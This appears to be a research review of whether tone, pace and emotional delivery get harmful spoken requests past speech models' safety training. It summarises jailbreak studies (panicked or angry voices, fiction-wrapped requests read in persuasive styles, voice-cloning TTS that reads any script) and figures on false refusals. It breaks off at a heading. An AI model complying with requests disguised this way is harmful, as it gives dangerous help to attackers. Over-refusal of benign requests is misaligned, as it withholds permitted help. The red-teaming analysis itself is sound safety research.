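# Expressive prosody and delivery style as a way past the safety training of speech models

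## What is delivery style, and how do speech models hear and produce it?

Speech models are AI systems that take in speech, produce it, or do both. They are widely used. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). A growing number of speech models respond to how a person talks as well as what they say, and many accept directions about how to talk back. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have been testing whether tone, cadence and emphasis can get a request past that training.

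### The parts of prosody

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of speech. It can serve a grammatical function, as when a rising pitch turns "You're leaving" into a question. It also carries paralinguistic information, which is whatever a voice conveys beyond words, such as emotion, urgency or confidence. A delivery style, such as panicked, commanding, whispered or fast speech, is a recognisable combination of prosodic features.

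Software can measure each part from a recording. Pitch corresponds to fundamental frequency, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close. Its average distinguishes a high voice from a low one, and its variance distinguishes a lively voice from a monotone. Loudness corresponds to intensity, measured in decibels. For timing, analysts count syllables per second and measure the pauses. Voice quality is harder to measure, and analysts usually estimate it from how the sound's energy divides between low and high frequencies. That division is part of why a thin voice and a bright one sound different at the same pitch.

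No single acoustic measure identifies an emotion. In *Exploring Prosodic Features Modelling for Secondary Emotions Needed for Empathetic Speech Synthesis*, a 2023 analysis of recorded sentences, apologetic, confident and worried speech had similar average fundamental frequencies and differed only in the range between the lowest and highest values. Using more measures has not solved the problem. One public toolkit extracts 62 from a recording, and an extended version uses 88, yet Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024) reviewed nearly three decades of research in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* and concluded that the mapping from sound to emotion is still unclear. They add that acted emotion differs acoustically from spontaneous emotion. Both points apply to any experiment with a "panicked" voice. The label describes the emotion the experimenter intended, and another laboratory's panicked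 voice may be higher, faster or shakier.

Prosody can change what a sentence means even when a plain transcript stays the same. In "I need you to stay calm", stressing "I" makes the request personal, while stressing "you" implies that other people are allowed to panic but the listener is not. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) point out in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* that tone also changes the sentence, since a doctor might say it gently to a frightened patient and a game character might shout it to a squad before battle.

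### From the microphone to the answer

Suppose somebody asks a voice assistant, "Can you tell me when the last train leaves?", speaking fast and close to tears.

A cascaded system runs three models in series. The first transcribes the speech, the second (an ordinary language model) writes a reply to the transcript, and the third reads the reply aloud. OpenAI built the original ChatGPT Voice this way. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on a newer design, explains that only text passes between the models, so emotion, prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model. Delivery can affect the reply only indirectly, when a hurried or whispered request is transcribed wrongly and the language model answers the wrong words.

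An audio-native model, often called a large audio-language model in papers, takes in audio directly. It usually has an encoder that turns the sound wave into lists of numbers, a projector that converts those into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself, or decoder, which writes the answer. This design does not require discarding the speaker's tone, but only experiments can show whether tone affects the answer. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tracked tone through these stages in *Heard but Not Heeded*.

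The researchers used recordings of four speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. At each layer of four open models, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the style from that layer's numerical output, and tested it on a speaker missing from its training data. Guessing would score 14.3%. The probes reached 82 to 85% in the upper layers of the encoders. In Qwen2-Audio, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they still scored 78 to 80% throughout the decoder. The researchers also asked three of the models to describe the tone in words. Qwen2-Audio was right 19.7% of the time, a smaller model called Chroma 22.6%, and Alibaba's later Qwen2.5-Omni 53.7%. Most of the style information was still present in the later layers, but the models made little use of it in their answers.

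To find out what the answers followed instead, Koduru and colleagues computed a "leakage ratio" for each model:

leakage ratio = NMI(described tone, words) / (NMI(described tone, words) + NMI(described tone, actual style))

NMI is normalised mutual information, a measure of how well one thing predicts another, from 0 (no relation) to 1. A ratio near 1 means that the model relied on the words, and a ratio near 0 that it relied on the sound. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.977, Chroma 0.844 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.272. These values are useful only for ranking the models, because the recordings contain far more distinct sentences than styles, which raises the ratio. When the team grouped the sentences into seven clusters, the ratios fell to 0.787, 0.318 and 0.020, in the same order. Qwen2-Audio labelled one sentence, a weather forecast about haze and thunderstorms, as neutral in all seven styles. For the same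 sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled the whispered version as whispering, the laughing one as happy and the sad one as sleepy.

Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to training: Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to generate speech, which would encourage it to retain information about how speech sounds. That is plausible, but the two Qwen models also have different projectors and decoders, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. A tone may also affect a model that cannot name it. Qwen2-Audio recognised a whisper only about 1% of the time, yet speaking style could still be read from its final layers, where it could alter other behaviour.

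In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) asked when an audio-native model behaves just like a cascade. The test relies on what Billa calls acoustic surplus, I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), which is the information that the audio A contains about the right answer Y minus the information that the transcript T contains about it. The surplus is close to zero for sorting news stories by topic, but not for spotting sarcasm. For each of three open audio-native models, Billa built a cascade around the same underlying language model and compared the answers one by one. On news topics, Ultravox agreed with its matched cascade almost completely (0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance), and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade, with a kappa between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks where the words suffice.

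All three open models did worse than an ordinary cascade at recognising emotions in television dialogue, so divergence did not mean better use of tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the one commercial model in the comparison, matched the cascade on emotion and beat it on sarcasm, 68.1% to 60.0%. *AzeroS* (2026) is more favourable to audio-native models, most of which trailed cascades on a benchmark of spoken questions but beat them on one where emotion and speaking style count. Readers therefore can't infer much from the label "audio-native" about how much tone a model picks up, and a result on one such model may not hold for another.

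OpenAI released GPT-Live, a newer commercial system, in July 2026. It is full-duplex, meaning that it takes in and produces audio at the same time, and it passes harder questions to a separate model in the background. Uberti and Malkani (2026) write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that cascades "ignored cues such as tone and pacing" and that models working directly on speech keep details that transcription loses. They also write that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate turns that a server pieces together from transcripts, and a filter that reads only a transcript has no access to tone.

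### Voices that take direction

A text-to-speech model turns written text into speech. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Conventional models are small or medium-sized networks built only for this task, and they read out whatever text they are given. The user can choose a voice but little else. In November 2024, OpenAI still told developers in *Steering Text-to-Speech for more dynamic audio generation* that its traditional speech service had no setting for tone or accent.

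The newer kind builds on an audio-native language model and accepts a style instruction, which is a request in words or tags for a certain emotion, pace or emphasis. General-purpose models of this kind have had safety training, so they can also refuse to speak. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini-audio refused to voice more than 80% of the sentences in a dataset of hate speech.

OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts, released in March 2025, is a good early example of a speech model whose delivery can be controlled with written instructions. Willison (2025), in *New audio models from OpenAI*, tried it on launch day. Users could choose among 11 voices, add an instruction such as "High-energy, eccentric, and slightly unhinged", and put stage directions inside the script. OpenAI's developer guide, *Text to speech*, lists accent, emotional range, intonation, impressions, speed, tone and whispering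 among the things a prompt can control. The directions did not always work, and the model sometimes said the word "Whisper" aloud when told to whisper a passage. Willison quotes an OpenAI employee who said that an earlier audio model, when asked to speak the sentence "What is the capital of Italy", would often say "Rome", and that the new one had extra training in reading the script exactly as written. Willison worried that the model might confuse the script with the instructions because it receives both in one stream.

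That extra training also has a side effect on safety. Chen and colleagues count gpt-4o-mini-tts among the models that, like conventional ones, voice any text. So a product can follow style instructions but have little ability to refuse harmful scripts.

By late 2026, detailed control of delivery had become a selling point. The synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs launched Eleven v4 in September. Users describe the delivery they want in plain language or insert tags such as "[laughs]" and "[said angrily in French accent]", in any of more than 90 languages. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS the same month, and *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) presents it and a lighter version as the company's most expressive audio models yet. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS controls accent, pacing and emotion, performs dialogue for two speakers, and copies an authorised voice from a 30-second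 sample (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*). OpenAI also opened a conversational model, GPT-Live-1, to outside developers in September, with more ways to customise the voice experience (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, came out in November and follows instructions better, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (凤凰网, 2026).

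### Refusals and ways around them

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it in how to respond. Refusal training is the part of this second stage that deals with harmful requests. The developer shows the model dangerous requests paired with refusals, or scores the model's own responses and reinforces the good ones. The developer also includes harmless requests that look dangerous, because a model trained only to refuse will refuse those too. Because the model learns to refuse from examples, it may refuse less reliably when an input is unlike them. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Now You Hear Me* that speech is one such input, because they think existing safeguards are mostly calibrated for text. Still, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) already concentrated on speech-to-speech use, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live* system card describes safety tests that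 start from real users' recordings. OpenAI also gave GPT-Live its own safety training and added safeguards that can redirect the model while it is speaking or end the conversation.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Yu and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful when the response explicitly contains or endorses the restricted content, so an evasive or off-topic reply is a failed attack even though it contains no refusal. Familiar jailbreaks change the wording of a request, for instance by wrapping it in a story. To check whether delivery alone can jailbreak a model, researchers can use a matched-text test, which keeps the words the same and changes only the delivery.

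The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that get a harmful answer. A second language model usually judges the answers (Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o), so the rate depends on the judge's instructions as well as on the choice of requests. It also depends on the number of tries. If each delivery of a request had an independent 10% chance of working, a test that tried five deliveries and counted any success would give a rate of 41%. Researchers call this kind of test Best-of-N.

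Delivery style can matter both in the speech a model hears and in the speech it produces. Yu and colleagues write the audio of a spoken request as a = g(x, s), where x is the words, s is the delivery style and g is the text-to-speech model that combines them. On the first route, an audio-native model receives a, and a change in s alone might get it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. This tests the safety training of the receiving model, so a human speaker could replace g. On the second route, the user gives x and s to the speech model and asks it to produce a. This tests the safety training of g, and any harm comes from the recording, which other people may hear and which Chen and colleagues expect to be more persuasive than the same words in text because of its tone and pace. A cascaded system largely closes the first route because its language model never receives s, but the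 second stays open if the system's text-to-speech model accepts style instructions.

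## Does the same request, spoken in a different tone, get a different answer?

For some models it does, though the size of the effect varies enormously. The two most direct studies kept the wording the same and changed the tone. In the first, from October 2025, most of the models that reliably refused harmful requests in a calm voice also refused them in an emotional one, but one model gave about five times as many harmful answers when the speaker sounded very angry. In the second, from July 2026, a model answered 4 of 95 harmful requests when they were spoken in a neutral voice and 38 when they were spoken in a panicked one.

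### What a matched-text test can show

Matched-text tests of speech models follow similar logic to experiments that Wallace Lambert and colleagues at McGill University ran on people in the 1960s. The researchers played listeners recordings of a bilingual speaker using French and English, without telling them that both voices belonged to one person. Because the speaker was the same, any difference in the listeners' ratings had to come from their attitudes to the languages.

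A model that used only the words would have the same information however the speaker sounded. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) uses this idea to test models that grade spoken conversations. Each test item has two recordings of the same words that call for different replies, so a grader that ignores the voice can't get both right.

The test only works if nothing except the delivery changes, and the speaker is the easiest thing to change by accident. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) measured false refusals of requests that sound harmful unless the background noise is taken into account. Qwen3-Omni, one of Alibaba's later models, wrongly refused 49.8% of these requests in a man's voice and 41.8% in a woman's. Emotion made less difference. The rate was 49.8% for neutral speech, 45.5% for fearful speech and 44.5% for happy speech. In Google's Gemini 2.5,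 the rate instead rose with emotion, from 65.8% for neutral speech to 67.3% for fearful and 68.5% for happy. If speakers change along with emotions, researchers could easily mistake one effect for the other.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) isolated the speaker's effect by giving Qwen2.5-Omni the same 290 items in voices of different apparent age and sex. It compared the voices using McNemar's test for matched experiments, which excludes items that had the same result in both voices and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than expected by chance.

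Mishearing can also distort the results. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) checked that each model had understood the request before scoring its answer for safety. But it used a single neutral voice throughout, so the check was not tested on whispered or hurried speech, which models are most likely to mishear.

If a panicked voice doesn't change a model's refusals, the model may be robust to panic or may not have detected it. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, separated these possibilities using harmless tasks. They wrote 353 questions in neutral and frustrated wording, then synthesised each wording in a neutral and a frustrated voice. They kept the speaker the same across the four versions of each question and gave all the recordings to eight models.

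The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on accuracy in seven of the eight models. But when Luo and colleagues asked the models to label the speaker's tone, none of them labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips with neutral wording. Human listeners judged the voices correctly 65.3% of the time. The models' steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if they did notice the frustration. Seven of the eight recognised strong acted anger in 73 to 100% of clips, so a null result for a mild tone may not carry over to a strong one. The one model whose accuracy did change, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 7.7 points higher with the frustrated voice but labelled only 1.7% of those clips frustrated, so a tone can evidently affect a model that doesn't report hearing it.

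### Six emotions, ten models

Early experiments on harmful requests used edited versions of existing recordings. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) changed features of spoken requests such as pitch, speed and loudness, and found that the effect depended on the model. On openly harmful questions, a "scream" version raised the attack success rate of SALMONN-7B, an open research model, from 31.4% to 49.4%, but lowered that of Qwen2-Audio from 16.8% to 13.1%. Some edits imitated human delivery only crudely, such as a tenfold increase in volume to represent emphasis.

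Feng, Liu and colleagues tested emotion more systematically in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025). They started with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. A text-to-speech model spoke each request neutrally and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness), each at low, medium and high intensity. This produced 16 versions of each request, or 8,320 recordings.

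To get the emotions right, the team had the text-to-speech model imitate clips from CREMA-D, a public collection of acted speech. At least three annotators then listened to every recording, and if they disagreed about the emotion or its intensity, the team synthesised it again. Annotators qualified by matching the official labels on a trial set of CREMA-D clips with at least 95% accuracy. When 2,443 people labelled the collection, they picked the intended emotion from sound alone only 40.9% of the time, according to *Emotion Recognition System from Speech and Visual Information* (2020). So although the screened annotators agreed on the emotions in the recordings, other listeners might hear many of them differently.

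Feng and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The non-refusal rate is the share of answers that contain no stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The unsafe rate is the share that GPT-4o judged to both follow the request and give harmful information, so it is closer to an attack success rate.

The non-refusal rate and the unsafe rate can move in opposite directions. SALMONN 7B had its highest non-refusal rate, 91.3%, with the angry voice, but its unsafe rate was 22.3%. With the neutral voice, the rates were 82.7% and 34.2%. Anger made the model refuse less often but also give harmful help less often, perhaps because it processed the angry recordings less accurately. The unsafe rate is the better measure of danger, and the table below gives it for all ten models. The last two columns show the emotions with the lowest and highest unsafe rates, averaged over the three intensities.

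| Model | Text (%) | Neutral speech (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.13 (angry) | 0.38 (sad) |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.88 | 0.38 | 0.38 (neutral, angry) | 1.03 (fearful) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.31 | 1.54 | 1.15 (angry) | 2.76 (sad) |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 2.12 | 1.73 | 1.73 (neutral) | 3.14 (disgusted, happy) |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 1.35 | 3.08 | 2.76 (angry) | 4.81 (disgusted) |
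| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 | 3.27 | 3.14 (sad) | 8.01 (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 19.04 | 17.50 | 12.82 (angry) | 17.50 (neutral) |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.65 | 34.23 | 21.73 (fearful) | 34.23 (neutral) |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.19 | 64.04 | 64.04 (neutral) | 71.79 (angry) |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.46 | 72.88 | 70.77 (angry) | 81.03 (disgusted) |

The first six models are fairly well aligned, with average unsafe rates below 5%. In five of them, the unsafe rate varies by about two percentage points or less across emotions. In the four weakly aligned models, it varies more, from 4.7 points for SpeechGPT to 12.5 for SALMONN 7B, but these models gave harmful answers so often in every voice that an attacker wouldn't need to act out an emotion.

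Feng and colleagues argue that even the safer models are unstable, because the unsafe rate in some of them varies with tone by about as much as its average. Qwen2-Audio, for example, gave 18 harmful answers to 1,560 angry recordings and 43 to 1,560 sad ones, more than double the rate. The gap may well be real, but the paper reports no significance tests, and the three recordings of each request are not independent trials. Qwen2.5-Omni gave only 2 harmful answers to the angry recordings and 6 to the sad ones.

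The emotion that drew the most unsafe answers differed between models. Angry speech had the highest unsafe rate in MiniCPM-o and Typhoon-audio, but the lowest or joint lowest in six of the other eight models. SpeechGPT and SALMONN 7B gave harmful answers most often when the speech was neutral. An attacker who knew which emotion worked best on one model would therefore know little about which would work best on another.

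For several models, switching from text to speech affected the rate of harmful answers more than emotion did. SALMONN 13B gave harmful answers to 48.5% of written requests and 72.9% of neutral spoken ones, a larger increase than any emotion added. Averaged over the six emotions, six of the ten models gave more harmful answers to speech than to text, and the other four gave fewer. But in *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a later set of safety tests, refusal rates for openly harmful requests stayed high in audio, and for the Gemini models they were higher than in text.

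MiniCPM-o is the clearest evidence that emotion can weaken a fairly safe model. It gave harmful answers to 17 of the 520 neutral recordings (3.3%). It gave 18 when the speaker was mildly angry, 19 when moderately angry and 88 (16.9%) when strongly angry. That last increase is too large to plausibly be chance. The table averages the three intensities, which obscures most of the increase because mild and moderate anger had almost no effect.

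### Is moderate emotion the most dangerous?

Feng and colleagues concluded that medium emotional intensity often poses the greatest risk, although they had expected stronger emotion to produce more harmful answers. They suggested that models may be more vulnerable to subtle, natural-sounding variation than to exaggerated cues. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by some of the same researchers, repeats the claim about medium intensity but omits the word "often".

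The evidence that medium intensity draws the most unsafe answers is weak. For each model, the team took the non-neutral emotion with the highest unsafe rate and compared its three intensities. Medium intensity had the highest unsafe rate for five of the ten models: Qwen2-Audio, DeSTA2.5-Audio, Typhoon-audio, SpeechGPT and Gemini-2.0-flash. Low intensity was highest for both SALMONN models, and high intensity for MiniCPM-o and Gemini-1.5-flash. Qwen2.5-Omni gave two harmful answers at each level. If intensity made no difference, medium would still come first in at least five of the nine untied models about one time in seven.

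Where medium intensity came first, it also led by only 1 to 17 requests out of 520. The largest differences favour other intensities. SALMONN 13B gave harmful answers to 458 mildly disgusted recordings and 376 moderately disgusted ones, and MiniCPM-o's jump came at the highest intensity. The data support the weaker claim that stronger emotion does not always mean more harmful answers.

Some uncertainty also remains about what the models were responding to, because an emotion changes many acoustic features together. The disgusted recordings lasted 8.35 seconds on average and the fearful ones 6.98, so part of any difference in the models' responses to them could come from speaking rate. Feng and colleagues say they kept the speaker's characteristics fixed, but give no measurement of how well this worked. Luo and colleagues measured this in their own recordings with software that compares voices,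 and found the versions of each question as similar as different recordings of one speaker normally are. Annotators confirmed that the synthetic speech matched the written requests, but nobody checked whether the models understood every version equally well.

Luo and colleagues also point out that safety studies such as this one do not test whether the models perceived the emotion. Some models are poor at this. On a test of emotional speech with neutral words in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), DeSTA2.5 scored 55.5%, Qwen2-Audio 49.8% and SALMONN 16.5%. All three scored above 86% when the words matched the emotion. Yet the SALMONN models' unsafe rates varied most across emotions, so they were probably reacting to something in the sound other than an emotion they had recognised.

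### Six deliveries of 95 requests

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, tested fewer requests and concentrated on one model, Qwen2-Audio. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar test set and synthesised each in six deliveries: neutral, panicked, angry, fast, commanding and whispered. They then dropped three requests because a transcript of the audio differed too much from the script, one for poor audio and one as a duplicate, leaving 95. They also equalised the loudness of the recordings, so volume alone can't explain the results.

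An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automated judges (two language models and a keyword-based classifier) classified it as harmful and it had a minimum amount of substantive content. On a sample of 200 answers labelled by human annotators, the automated verdicts agreed well with the human majority (Cohen's kappa of 0.76). The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio, with one attempt per request in each delivery style.

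| Delivery | Harmful answers (of 95) | Words per minute | Pitch variance (neutral = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Panicked | 38 | 185 | 2.4 |
| Angry | 35 | 175 | 1.8 |
| Fast | 32 | 235 | 1.1 |
| Commanding (different speaker) | 29 | 140 | 0.9 |
| Whispered | 28 | 120 | 0.4 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even in the case least favourable to panic, where none of the four requests that worked in the neutral voice also worked in the panicked one, 38 requests would have worked only in the panicked voice and 4 only in the neutral voice. A set of 42 coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in ten million attempts.

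It is harder to say which part of the delivery was responsible. Panicked speech was faster than neutral speech and varied more in pitch, while whispered speech was slower and varied less, yet both made Qwen2-Audio much more compliant. The fast preset came closest to changing speed alone, since its pitch variance was almost the same as in neutral speech, and it worked on 32 requests. That is a surprisingly strong result, because when Cheng and colleagues played recordings to the same model at 1.5 times the normal rate, the attack success rate on openly harmful questions rose by only 1.1 points.

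Qian and Li used a male voice for the commanding preset because they couldn't get the original female voice low enough. They report no neutral readings by the male voice, so its 29 successes could come from the commanding delivery, the change of speaker or both. The other five deliveries use the same voice, so the main finding doesn't depend on this preset.

Qian and Li also found that 44 of the 95 requests worked in at least one of the six deliveries, and 40 worked in at least one of the five that share a voice. Panic alone worked on 38 of those 40, so the other four same-voice deliveries added only two requests. If the six deliveries had succeeded independently, they would have reached about 84 requests. The actual total is much lower because the deliveries mostly worked on the same requests.

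Recognition errors are a weaker objection here because the transcript check removed the worst recordings, and a model that had badly misheard a request would struggle to give a substantive harmful answer to it. Still, Qwen2-Audio could have missed a single alarming word and understood the rest. Qian and Li acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that their speech came from one commercial synthesiser and was mostly English. They have not released the recordings or code because of the risk of misuse, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment on the same material. Feng and colleagues did release their dataset.

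### Does the effect extend to GPT-4o?

Qian and Li gave the same recordings to GPT-4o's audio version, and 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%) got a harmful answer in at least one of the six deliveries. They report a success rate of 2.1% with a single neutral recording. The first rate is more than seven times the second, but it allows six attempts per request instead of one, so the difference may not all be due to expressive delivery.

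The comparison is uneven, though, because the neutral side had only one try and the other side had six. If every neutral try had an independent 2.1% chance of success, six of them would work on about 12% of requests, or 11 of 95. The real number would probably be lower, because repeated tries usually succeed on the same few vulnerable requests. But Qian and Li did not run six neutral tries, and they give no results for GPT-4o on individual deliveries, so the difference between fifteen successes and a possible eleven is suggestive at best.

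Their other cross-model results have the same weakness. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 21.2% with six deliveries, against 2.3 to 3.4% for single tries with text or neutral speech. SALMONN reached 39.8%, against 5.1 to 7.2%. Six independent tries at the higher of those baselines would give about 19% for Gemini and 36% for SALMONN. Qwen2-Audio's total of 44% is well above the equivalent figure of about 22%, and its single-try results don't have this problem.

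Yu and colleagues gave commercial models the same plain harmful requests in a neutral and then an urgent voice, and found little difference. The attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Emotional voices and emotional words

People who sound desperate usually choose desperate words too. To find out whether wording or delivery matters more, Qian and Li added phrases expressing urgency, anger or authority to the 95 requests and played them to Qwen2-Audio in a flat voice. Eleven requests worked, compared with 4 when the wording was plain and the voice flat. With emotional delivery, 44 worked with plain wording and 48 with emotional wording, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Qian and Li conclude that prosody was the dominant factor.

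Here too, emotional audio and emotional wording may not have had equal numbers of tries. No single delivery worked on more than 38 requests, and 44 is the total for all six deliveries combined. The 44 for emotional audio is therefore almost certainly a Best-of-N result with N equal to six, and it includes the commanding preset, which has a different speaker. Qian and Li do not say how many emotionally worded versions of each request they played to the model.

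Their conclusion holds despite this problem, but the size of the gap may not. If the model heard one emotionally worded version of each request, the fair comparison is with one delivery at a time. Even whispering, the least effective delivery, worked on 28 requests, against 11 for emotional wording. Voice would then work on 2.5 to 3.5 times as many requests as wording, instead of the 4 times in the headline numbers. If the model heard several worded versions of each request, a single version would have worked on 11 requests at most, and voice would be further ahead. The result applies only to the phrases that Qian and Li wrote, so it does not show that wording in general is a weak way to attack a model.

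### Human speakers and kinds of harm

Every result so far comes from synthetic or edited speech, and a model might react to oddities in synthesised panic that human voices lack. Qian and Li ran a small check with three human speakers, who each recorded the same 20 requests. Panicked readings, for which the speakers were coached, drew harmful answers in 25 of 60 cases (41.7%), and commanding readings did so in 19 of 60 (31.7%). Both rates are close to those for Qwen2-Audio with synthetic speech.

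That suggests the effect isn't purely an artefact of synthesis, but Qian and Li report no results for the same people reading the requests calmly. The 20 requests may have been easier than average, or the model may refuse human speakers less often whatever their tone. The 60 recordings also share only 20 requests and three speakers, so they provide less information than 60 separate trials would. In another small test, the researchers replayed recordings through a phone a metre from the microphone. Harmful answers still occurred, at lower rates than with direct digital input, but the full counts are not available.

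Some kinds of harmful request seemed more sensitive to delivery than others, but the categories are too small for firm conclusions. In at least one of the six deliveries, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 10 of 15 requests about self-harm, 10 of 17 about illegal activities, 7 of 16 about violence, 7 of 17 about invading privacy, 6 of 16 about misinformation and 4 of 14 about hate speech. The high rate for self-harm is worrying because a person in real distress might well ask about it in a panicked voice. Yet even the widest of the fifteen gaps between categories, the one between self-harm and hate speech, is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.07 on Fisher's exact test). Qian and Li also give no breakdown for neutral speech alone, so some of the differences may exist without any change in tone.

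## How much does delivery add when the wording is also changed?

In two studies that combined rewording with expressive delivery, the delivery raised attack success further. In one, putting harmful requests inside a story raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o Realtime from 1% to 47% in a neutral voice, and an expressive voice added about 13 percentage points on average. In the other, varying the voice added 2 to 15 points to the success rate of emotionally reworded requests, depending on the model.

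### Five persuasive voices

Yu and colleagues took their delivery styles from research on how people persuade each other. They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts read each request in five styles (authoritative, warm, urgent, calm and playful) and once with no style instruction. The style instructions also specified different accents, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of prosody and accent.

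The requests came from AdvBench and two similar test sets, JailbreakBench (300 requests) and MaliciousInstruct (100). The main experiment used an existing jailbreak to wrap each request in layers of fiction. Each story was the same in every voice, so comparing the voices is still a matched-text test, but with disguised requests instead of plain ones. GPT-4o judged the answers and was told to count an answer as harmful if any part of it broke the rules, even if it was labelled as fiction. That probably raised the success rates in every condition, but it shouldn't favour one voice over another.

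Yu and colleagues base their playful style on persuasion research that is only loosely related to it. They cite *How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019), in which 24 people read a product review aloud twice, once normally and once trying to persuade a listener to buy the product. Across four experiments, trying to persuade with the voice worked even when listeners noticed the attempt, because the speakers sounded more confident and no less sincere. These speakers tended to talk louder and vary their volume more, whereas the playful style has a relaxed rhythm and is meant to reduce social distance.

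### What the voice adds to a story

The table shows attack success rates for the fictional requests. The "average" column gives the mean rate across the five styles, and the "best" column gives the highest rate any one style reached on that set.

| Model | Request set | Text (%) | Neutral voice (%) | Average of five styles (%) | Best style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | AdvBench | 44.4 | 48.1 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
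| GPT-4o Realtime | JailbreakBench | 40.0 | 47.3 | 60.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | MaliciousInstruct | 43.0 | 49.0 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | AdvBench | 86.2 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | JailbreakBench | 84.0 | 88.0 | 86.1 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MaliciousInstruct | 73.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AdvBench | 98.8 | 56.2 | 80.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | JailbreakBench | 76.7 | 62.3 | 68.2 | 70.3 |
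| Qwen2.5-Omni | MaliciousInstruct | 93.0 | 66.0 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

The clearest evidence for an effect of delivery is from GPT-4o Realtime. On AdvBench and JailbreakBench, all five styles beat the neutral voice, by 5.6 to 19.3 points. On MaliciousInstruct, the smallest set, four of the five did no better than the neutral voice. No style was consistently the best: the urgent one led on AdvBench, the warm one on JailbreakBench and the playful one on MaliciousInstruct. (The results list "assertive clarity" where the description of the method has "urgent directive". These appear to be the same style.)

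Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers to 84 to 90% of the fictional requests when they were spoken in a neutral voice, which left little room for delivery to raise the rate. The average style raised it by 3 points on AdvBench and lowered it slightly on the other two sets. On MaliciousInstruct, the rate was 73% with text, 90% with the neutral voice and 86% with Yu and colleagues' method. They describe the rise from 73% to 86% as "drastic", but it came from speaking the request, since style added nothing on average.

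Their main comparison with text reports only the best style for each set, so delivery appears to have a larger effect than it would with a typical style. They also write that styled audio raises success rates by 10 to 20 points over plain synthetic speech, averaged across models, but their detailed results show a smaller gain. Averaged over the three models and three sets, each style adds 6 to 8 points, and picking the best style for each set adds 11.

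A similar problem affects their test of whether delivery matters beyond the switch to audio. For GPT-4o Realtime on AdvBench, they report 44.4% with text, 48.6% with a neutral voice and 57.9% with the authoritative style. In the detailed results, however, the authoritative style scored 53.65%, while the urgent style scored 57.88%, the highest of the five. The authoritative style therefore added about 5 points to the neutral score, not 9.3. The figures for the other two models also match the highest-scoring style instead of the authoritative one.

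### Refusals and malfunctions in Qwen2.5-Omni

Expressive delivery seems to have helped most with Qwen2.5-Omni, where the average style scored 6 to 24 points higher than the neutral voice. These gains are hard to interpret.

The neutral baseline is uncertain because Yu and colleagues give the neutral voice's success rate on AdvBench as 56.2% in one place and 80.3% in another. The average style adds 24 points to the lower figure but nothing to the higher one.

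The second is that only 13.1% of failed spoken requests to Qwen2.5-Omni were genuine refusals. In the rest, the model stopped partway through its answer, repeated the same sentence or two indefinitely, or did both. This explains why text worked better than any voice on all three sets, unlike on GPT-4o Realtime. It also means that a delivery style could raise the success rate without weakening the model's safety training, just by producing recordings that the model processes more reliably, so that it finishes more of its answers.

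### The 98% result

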